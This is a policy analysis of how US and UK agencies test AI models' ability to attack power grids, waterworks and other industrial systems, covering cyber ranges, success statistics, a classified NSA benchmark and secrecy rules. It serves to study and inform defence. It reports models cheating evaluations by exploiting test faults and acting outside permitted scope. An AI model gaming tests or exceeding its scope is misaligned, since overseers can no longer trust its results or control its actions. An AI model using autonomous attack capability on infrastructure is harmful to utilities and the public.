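Stormbreaker grew out of Mjölnir, which CESER announced three months earlier. Mjölnir is a Livermore testbed for AI that helps run or plan the grid. A utility or vendor uploads its model and chooses from a range of attacks. The platform then measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly, whether it exposes sensitive data, and how it performs when something else has failed or an intruder has compromised it.

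For example, a utility choosing between two programs that forecast electricity demand could feed both slightly falsified temperature readings. If one forecast is then off by 2% and the other by 15%, the utility knows which program is less affected by false data and by how much. The U.S. Department of Energy presents such direct comparisons as one of Mjölnir's main uses.

Idaho National Laboratory's TAIGR (Testing for AI Grid Resilience) tests similar products but can use much larger equipment, including the laboratory's own test grid. Huffman reports that some modern relays, the devices that detect faults and overloads, already use AI features to automate certain controls. An error in one of these relays could disconnect a healthy power line, and engineers can observe such an error on a test grid without cutting off power to customers.

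TAIGR began with a two-day workshop in 2025 for utilities, vendors, regulators and academics. Many vendors were eager to sell AI tools but acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. The laboratory and its industry partners then started a project called AMARANTH, with funding from the Energy Department's Grid Deployment Office, to address the industry's main concerns about safety and resilience. As of August 2025, TAIGR's working groups had not yet developed their test procedures.

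Idaho promises a "transparent methodology" that experts from industry, the laboratories and government will have checked. That is more open than most of the other programmes, but Idaho could still keep the results private. Participation in TAIGR will be voluntary, as it is in CyTRICS, the equipment-testing programme Idaho modelled it on. Vendors that suspect their products are weak can decline to take part, so even if Idaho published every result, the products on the market would probably look better than they are.

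Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes four projects that CESER has funded under AI-FORTS. One of them, STAISYS, takes a more statistical approach. It will put AI into emulated energy systems, attack it on a large scale and estimate both the damage and the uncertainty of that estimate. The other three projects are about defence. CyPhyAI will choose responses to an attack and either recommend them or carry them out automatically. CALYPSO will explain the causes of an attack to operators and give a confidence level for the explanation. GANDALF will use language models to look for anomalies in grid data, and its team also plans to measure how often the models hallucinate.

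Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a CESER-sponsored project that uses machine learning to detect and counter attacks on small energy sources such as solar panels and batteries. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) and Cornell Tech are developing a procedure for attacking that AI to find its flaws, according to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*. The project's next phase is due to include tests with physical equipment connected to a simulation.

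### Cyber-GOAT and the search for weaknesses in the grid

NLR, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, also has a project called Cyber-GOAT (Cybersecurity Using Generative AI-Based Offensive and Automated Testing). NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes it in one sentence, as a project to develop an AI-powered tool that will run red-team tests on its own in OT environments, based on real attack scenarios. It sounds much like ALOHA, since both start from attacks that have happened or plausibly could, but NLR has not said which model Cyber-GOAT uses or how far the work has progressed.

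NLR's wider research on malicious AI may be more revealing than ALOHA, which received a description of the attack in advance. The laboratory's staff study how models could scan networks, identify devices and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), adapting as the target changes. An attacker facing an unfamiliar plant would have to do all of this. Much of the laboratory's work on AI and security takes place on its ARIES Cyber Range, which can connect simulated energy systems to real devices. Researchers can therefore imitate a large grid and still see how real equipment reacts.

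Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reported in November that department officials said AI was also helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. These dependencies matter because they can let a small failure spread. If a power cut stops the compressors on a gas pipeline, for instance, the power stations that burn the gas may shut down too, making the cut bigger. An attacker who knew about that link could cause a large blackout by disabling fairly minor equipment.

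This work finds vulnerabilities rather than scoring the AI. Gold Eagle, a White House initiative launched in July 2026, does the same, using newer models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. S&P Global (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that passes threat and repair information to defenders in government and industry.

Officials find AI useful for identifying flaws, which is some evidence that it could help attackers, who need to find flaws too. The evidence is weak because defenders can give the model network plans, source code and equipment manuals that an outsider would have to steal first. An attacker who finds a flaw also still has to reach the device and exploit the flaw without setting off an alarm.

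### The public evidence on offensive capability

The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* says the department is "leading the way" in adversarial testing of AI, including against cyber threats to the power grid. This may be true, but it would be hard to prove from what the laboratories have published. Their one detailed example of an AI attack involves a water plant. It used a model from 2025 and a known attack, and the number of runs is unknown.

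Organisations with less specialised equipment have published more. *CritBench* (2026), an academic benchmark, tests five language models on 81 tasks set in digital substations. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes experiments that Booz Allen, a consulting firm and government contractor, ran in its own isolated OT laboratory. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. In one case, a model started from an already compromised device at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

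Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when clients worry about AI. But its results are better evidence of offensive ability than ALOHA's, because the models had to deal with unfamiliar systems and the equipment moved. If a contractor can get these results, the national laboratories very likely can too, because they have better equipment and, through [the agreements with developers](#), possibly less restricted models. The laboratories' silence is poor evidence that AI can't attack a plant. They may have chosen not to publish, or Stormbreaker and Cyber-GOAT may be too new to have produced much.

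The models succeeded in every Booz Allen test, so the results don't show where they would have failed. A utility would learn more from a series of tests that added one protection at a time until a current model could no longer reach the pump. Livermore designed limit discovery to do this.

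## How the UK tests AI against industrial systems

The UK has published slightly more than the US laboratories on how often AI attacks on industrial equipment succeed. In May 2026, its AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an Anthropic model had completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a small sample from one simulation, but AISI gave the number of attempts, which nobody has done for ALOHA.

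### Who does what

AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests what models can do, often before their release. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, knows more about how real attackers behave and advises the organisations they attack.

AISI consults NCSC when it builds its harder cyber ranges, and in March 2026 they published joint advice on using AI for defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* summarises the suggested uses, which include looking for misconfigured systems, sorting alerts for analysts, and responding to an attack by blocking traffic or quarantining a suspicious process. Automated responses need more care in a waterworks than in an office, because an AI that wrongly blocks traffic between a controller and an operator's screen may leave the operator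 unable to see the state of the physical process.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership that funds and coordinates research. A British minister announced it at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). Security Matters describes the money as a first round of funding meant to attract investment from industry. The government partners include the Foreign Office, GCHQ, NCSC, AISI and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, according to Plexal, a company that runs LASR's work with industry. The other partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

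According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, Oxford studies supply chain risks and national preparedness, among other things. Belfast works on AI-based security technology, and the Turing Institute does research for national security and brings in other universities. When LASR launched, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* observed that AISI seemed to do much of the same work. The two overlap somewhat, but LASR focuses more on protecting AI systems from attack. Its listed areas of interest are AI supply chains, AI agents, and the computers and networks that AI runs on.

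None of LASR's published research appears to concern OT. The closest thing is a workshop on critical infrastructure that Plexal organised for LASR in May 2025. According to techUK's *Securing critical national infrastructure from AI cyber risks*, the topics included attackers using AI against OT, with a particular interest in AI other than language models. The Turing Institute is developing Smoke and Mirrors, a tool that uses AI to imitate an industrial network and expose what malware does. DIGIT describes the tool as the institute's own, and there's no sign that LASR paid for it. However, LASR's website is a poor guide to its output, since in May 2026 the home page still had Latin placeholder text in place of research vacancies.

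For evidence on whether AI can attack a plant, then, the UK's public record consists almost entirely of AISI's work.

### The Cooling Tower range

AISI's first two cyber ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In spring 2026, AISI reported results on both for seven language models dating from August 2024 to February 2026. On Cooling Tower, even the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

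The models did better with more computation, which AISI measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. That gain is modest for ten times the computation, but an attacker needs only money to get it. A model that failed at 100 million tokens might therefore have succeeded with a higher limit.

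AISI next tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, each of which tests a specific skill. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But it could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections of that range, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warns against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT.

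The April result is therefore weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment. AISI could measure that skill more directly by starting the model beyond the IT sections, next to the controllers. But many real attacks on OT begin in the office network, so a test that includes the IT sections better shows what an intruder could achieve from there.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Both checkpoints had the same name, so someone who read only that "Mythos Preview" had failed in April would have been out of date within weeks, even though Anthropic had not released a new model.

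Cooling Tower has far fewer steps than The Last Ones but isn't easier. If every step is equally hard and the model gets one chance at each, a 30% success rate over Cooling Tower's seven steps implies about 84% per step (0.84⁷ ≈ 0.30), while a 60% success rate over the 32 steps of The Last Ones implies about 98%. Under the same assumptions, improving from 84% to 95% per step would raise the success rate on Cooling Tower from 30% to about 70%. These figures are rough, because in real runs a model can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others.

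AISI describes the networks in its ranges as small and undefended. It gives the model initial access, so the model doesn't have to break in from outside. No defenders are watching, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

How much these limits matter depends on the target. A large power company has security staff who might notice and disconnect an intruder, so its real risk is probably a good deal lower than the score implies. A small town's waterworks may have nobody watching the network at night, so the lack of defenders in the test distorts the result less. The initial access gives the AI a bigger advantage in both cases, though real attackers do find ways in, as they did at the Minnesota water systems.

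### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed if AISI repeated the test thousands of times.

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, by the common standard of accepting a 5% risk of error. At that rate, it would fail each attempt 74% of the time and all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). In its account of the April test, AISI doesn't say how many attempts there were at Cooling Tower. If there were ten, as there were for The Last Ones, the model that "could not complete" the range might have been able to complete it about a quarter of the time. With only five attempts, the limit would be about 45%.

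For three successes in ten, the standard calculation gives a range of roughly 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, the chance of three or more successes would be less than about 2.5%, and three or fewer would be equally unlikely if the true rate were above 65%. This calculation allows for error in both directions, so it is a little stricter than the one that gave 26%, and it makes zero in ten compatible with a rate of up to 31%.

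The two ranges overlap, so the Cooling Tower results alone don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better. If two equally good checkpoints made ten attempts each and three of the twenty succeeded, all three successes would come from the newer checkpoint about 11% of the time. The newer checkpoint probably was better, because it also did better on The Last Ones, but "from 0% to 30% in a month" is far too precise a description of the change.

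The three successes prove that a model can complete this attack on this range. That is enough for some purposes; an agency deciding whether to warn operators, for example, doesn't need to know whether the success rate is 20% or 40%.

The uncertainty matters a great deal for other purposes, such as helping a regulator decide how much small utilities should spend on monitoring. A criminal who tries the same attack on five similar, unmonitored plants has about a 30% chance of getting into at least one if the success rate is 7%, and an 83% chance if it is 30%. If the rate is 65%, he is almost certain to succeed. AISI would need about 80 attempts to estimate a rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points either way.

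All ten attempts were on the same simulated plant. More attempts on it would reduce only the uncertainty due to luck, and AISI would still not know how the model would do against another manufacturer's controllers. To find out, AISI would need more ranges, or something like Stormbreaker's method of moving the same setup to different equipment.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that reaches the goal by exploiting a fault in the test may get credit for an attack it could not carry out elsewhere. Testers can catch this by reading the record of each run, which is easier with ten runs than with 80. AISI has since released a tool, Transect, to help with this.

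### Zero Energy and the results since May

AISI does not appear to have published a Cooling Tower result for any model since the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, or announced a harder OT range. It has published a result on a harder IT range, called Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this range as the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, the range is unrelated to power stations.

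AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted weaknesses in its earlier ranges for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

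| Range | Type | Model | Successes | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | IT | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | IT | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | IT | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | OT | Mythos Preview, April | None; attempts not stated | Up to 31%, if 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | OT | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
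| Zero Energy | IT | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | IT | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Twelve successes in a row is much stronger evidence than three out of ten. Even on a pessimistic estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this range about three-quarters of the time. AISI also saw new behavior from the Astra models, which formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

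GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in her title refer to its fastest run, which cost about $50. At $168 each, 80 attempts would cost about $13,400. If runs on Cooling Tower cost a similar amount, money probably isn't what prevents AISI from measuring the success rate there properly.

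The test was in some ways more realistic than the earlier ones, but still not very close to an attack on a live company. The range had automated security controls but no security team to respond to the models' actions. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the test, unlike in the released model.

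In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower. A model that can reliably find its own way through a better-secured IT network would probably get past that part and reach the controllers more often. Zero Energy contains no evidence on whether it would then know what to do with them, but Booz Allen's experiments suggest that it might.

The general pace of progress is another reason to treat the May figure as out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At this rate it would nearly triple between May and December, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already beaten the trend. But the estimate comes from exercises such as reverse engineering and attacking websites, so progress on controllers may be slower or faster.

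On the day AISI published Zero Energy, NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. A waterworks can reduce its exposure by disconnecting a controller from the internet, which would have a large effect for little money. It will struggle to install patches within hours because it can't take equipment offline at such short notice.

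### What AISI publishes and what it leaves out

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the results 18 days later, with a technical report that gives the cost and duration of the runs and discloses the setup mistake. Few of the US programmes have published anything comparable. AISI has even published American results. In July 2026 it released a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a month after the US administration had stopped CAISI from releasing its own assessments.

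AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, disclosed that models had acted outside their permitted scope during the institute's own tests. AISI's willingness to publish this failure is a good reason to trust its other reports somewhat more, since an organisation managing its image would have been tempted to keep quiet.

AISI's openness has been less useful on operational technology (OT). It reported that three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower succeeded, but didn't say in its May announcement where the other seven stopped. If they stopped in the IT sections, a utility should worry most about its office network. If they reached the controllers and failed there, the industrial equipment was still an obstacle, and the utility would want to know which part of it stopped them. AISI could probably explain this in a sentence without helping attackers.

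Several things could explain why AISI has published no Cooling Tower results since May. It may have dropped the range because newer models complete it every time, as often happens with tests that become too easy. It also had less time for testing because it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to improve its security. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, after security work supported by NCSC. Or AISI may have newer results that it considers too sensitive to release. The first explanation would be bad news for plant operators and the second would be neutral, so they can't infer much from the lack of results. They would learn more from a single line giving the current success rate, even if AISI withheld all details of how the attacks worked.

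## The classified US benchmark run by the National Security Agency

The US government's own test of AI hacking ability is much more secret than AISI's. Its tasks and pass mark are classified, and none of its scores are public. President Trump ordered the test in June 2026 and gave the NSA's director the main say over which models count as dangerous enough for special handling.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

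An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Trump signed this one on 2 June, and its official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified "benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
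2. They set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

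Developers don't have to take part. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval for developing or releasing AI models.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the 30 days as coming before a model's public release, but in the order they come before its release to trusted partners, which may be much earlier. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March, the government could start testing on 30 January, and the public might not get the model until April.

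Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week. Even the full period is better suited to running an existing test than to building a new one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so testers could fit about 46 such runs into 30 days one after another, and many more in parallel. But AISI needed five months to build that range. If a new model was unexpectedly good with industrial controllers and the NSA had no suitable range ready, the agency probably wouldn't have time to build one.

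The order isn't entirely clear about what the NSA director decides. It gives him "such a determination" after mentioning both the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, he decides which models meet the threshold. In a letter, the Office of Republican Senator Budd (2026) interprets the same passage as letting him decide when to share assessments. The wording could also mean that he sets the threshold. If he both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, he could move it to get the answer he wants for a particular model, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

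In October 2024, before Trump's order, President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that directed the NSA to develop classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks. It also made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the main government contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. Trump's order gives the NSA director the final say and gives the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only a consulting role through NIST.

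### Whether the benchmark includes industrial equipment

The order refers to cyber capabilities in general and doesn't mention OT. Nothing public shows whether the benchmark includes attacks on pumps, circuit breakers or other industrial equipment.

There is weak evidence both ways. The NSA helped write the international guidance on AI in OT, and protecting infrastructure is one of the order's stated aims. But the order's list of agencies for the benchmark doesn't include the Energy Department, whose laboratories have much of the suitable equipment. The department could still be involved, because other agencies may join "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear who should do the technical work and with what resources.

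A benchmark without OT might still be good enough for deciding which models need special handling. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the attack on an office network in April, before any model had completed Cooling Tower, so a threshold based on office networks would have flagged that model in time. Such a threshold might miss a weaker model given special tools for communicating with controllers. The benchmark would also be of little help to a water company that wanted to know whether its controllers could withstand an intruder already inside the office network.

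The water company might never see the result. The order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers" and does not mention operators in that provision. Under a separate provision, CISA should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service also gives infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners.

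A utility could therefore receive a powerful model to search its own network for flaws without learning how well that model can attack a plant. The model would still be worth having, because finding and fixing flaws helps a waterworks more than knowing a benchmark score, provided it has someone who can use the model safely around equipment that has to keep running. But the utility would also want the score to help it decide how much to spend on monitoring and how soon.

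### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework, a separate document, contains the terms on which developers hand over their models. On 3 August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official who said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The framework is supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure while the government has access to the models.

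White House staff went over the framework with a larger group of companies the next day. Forlini's sources said the group included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. The official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. So the administration seems to be keeping the framework private by choice.

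| Part of the system | What is public |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and scoring | Nothing; the order makes the process classified |
| Threshold for a covered model | Nothing; it is also classified, according to Axios |
| Decisions on particular models | No official list |
| Terms of the framework | The outline in the order |
| Trusted partners | No official list |

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That question matters to the UK because Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI in September. No public evidence connects that decision to the framework, but outsiders can't rule out a connection without reading the document.

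The NSA has been more open about what it wants. At a conference in Maryland in August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models". According to Defense One, he did not name the companies involved in the discussions or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model on the company's servers, running a copy inside a government facility, or having the model attack classified networks to test their security. Only the last is necessarily a test. Kosiba's remarks are better evidence of the agency's ambitions than of how much testing it had done, and they did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running.

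The programme also doesn't cover "all the models". The White House told developers in August that it would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. This is a large gap, since a criminal can strip the safeguards from such a model and use it without a company watching. Early access, the programme's main tool, would work less well for foreign open-weight models than for American ones, because foreign developers are unlikely to give their models to the NSA before release.

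### The halt to CAISI's reports and the testing that stayed public

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The story, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the order. The stated worry was that people might misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

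That worry may have been sincere, but relations between the White House and CAISI were already bad. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. It is hard to know how much the June decision was about security and how much about who should control AI policy.

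In his letter of 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

The halt was either short or partial. On 8 July, CAISI finished a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and later made it public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI also assessed the next version, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It is not publicly known whether the administration ever formally lifted the June instruction.

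In the joint test that CAISI and AISI published in July, Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. NIST (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had already completed this range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The published comparison includes scores for closed models too, so the government has not treated every cyber score as secret.

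All the model assessments that CAISI is known to have released on its own since June are of Chinese models. This may not be much of a change, since the two earlier reports Budd cites were about DeepSeek. But combined with the NSA programme's rules, it means the US government publishes its findings on Chinese open-weight models but mostly keeps its findings on the best American models to itself.

CAISI's reports are useful to a utility because they show roughly how many months open-weight models are behind closed ones, and open-weight models are the ones a criminal can most easily use without supervision. If a closed model can do something today, an open-weight one may be able to do it within the year. But The Last Ones is an office network, and CAISI does not appear to have published a score for any model on industrial equipment.

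Other public work on testing has continued. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July on the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that CAISI developed with Scale AI, followed in October. That month the NSA and CAISI, among others, also issued public advice on preparing for AI-related incidents. In November, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives a deadline of 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

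The DualChem results and the uplift draft make it hard to argue that dangerous capabilities are too sensitive to discuss at all. The NSA could in principle publish scores but not questions, as Scale did, although its choice of tasks may reveal more about its own methods than chemistry questions reveal about anyone's.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate its American users from the rest. Parts of the NSA also lost access to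 Mythos 5.

Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. Forlini writes that the government worked with the company during that time to strengthen security.

The benchmark and the framework were not due until August, so there is no reason to think a benchmark score led to the withdrawal. The episode still shows how a restricted judgement can have public effects. Customers could see that officials considered the models a serious risk, but not whether the problem was the models' hacking ability, weak safeguards or the danger of theft. When the models came back, customers couldn't tell how much of the risk had gone. A power company had almost no information for judging whether its controllers were in more danger on 12 June than the week before, or in less danger on 1 July.

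OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

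These could have been improvised emergency responses that the framework would then replace with something more orderly. News from December suggests that the interventions continued. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or give dates, so some may be the ones from June. If there are others, the government has been making similar decisions without the public finding out.

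VandeHei also claims that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. This is probably too strong. CAISI has found flaws in OpenAI's products, and to test attacks on a power grid or water system, the NSA would likely need to borrow equipment and engineers from the national laboratories.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The administration has published little about its reasons, but several are plausible. A benchmark that draws on the NSA's knowledge of real attacks could expose that knowledge. If the tasks leaked, developers might also train on them, which would make the scores meaningless. Companies are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried that China might steal American AI companies' work on breaking encryption.

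Some of the administration's opponents accept part of this. According to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. His argument supports early testing, but an agency can test early and publish later, as AISI does.

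The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark's tasks and weaker for the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold might adjust a model to score just below it, but developers are among the few outsiders with whom the order allows the government to share its assessments. Keeping the threshold secret therefore does little to stop developers, who have the most reason to cheat, unless the NSA decides not to tell them. A foreign intelligence service that knew the threshold would learn something about what the US considers dangerous, but it could test released models itself.

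The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework, which contains rules rather than attack methods. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to release it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The government could remove anything about the security of its test facilities and publish the rest. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act for information about the framework (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

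Many critics also dispute the word "voluntary". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer can safely refuse a government request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president couldn't lawfully impose licensing without a statute, and that the order does not invoke one. Export controls, however, gave the administration another way to keep a model off the market.

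The critics are right that the pressure is real, since one company had to withdraw its models and another delayed a launch within a month of the order. "Licensing" may be too generous a description, because an applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria and can appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained of an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly worries that secret rules could let an administration favour its friends without anyone finding out, for example by giving one political party early access to a model.

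Secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The remark spread widely online. According to Defense One (2026), a US official later told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can break into a network during an authorised exercise. But the public could not check how many systems the model had entered, what access it started with, or whether any of those systems controlled physical equipment.

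The NSA can warn people without publishing everything it knows. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, and the NSA then issued a public warning and specific guidelines on replacing vulnerable encryption. A similar warning for waterworks could describe the type of attack that current models can complete and the protections that stop such attacks, without giving the commands. The NSA does not appear to have issued one based on the benchmark.

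## The rules that decide which test results may be published

President Trump's order specifically named the NSA's benchmark and made it secret. For most other tests of AI on industrial equipment, officials have to use general secrecy rules to decide what they can publish. Those rules were all written before today's language models existed. Four US rules matter most.

| Rule | Who invokes it | What it covers | How long it lasts | If someone discloses the information |
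|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials with written authority | Government-controlled information whose release would damage national security | Usually 10 years, or up to 25; longer for some flaws | It stays classified; the leaker may lose their job or face prosecution |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) | The company that submits the information | Non-public security information that a company volunteers | No fixed end | A federal employee faces dismissal, a fine and up to a year in prison |
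| Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) | The Energy Department or the federal energy regulator | Design details and weaknesses of important energy systems | Up to 5 years, renewable | Federal employees face sanctions |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies and others outside the federal government | Signs of attack, security flaws and defences | No end date for information already shared | Agencies must have sanctions for staff who break the rules |

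### Classification

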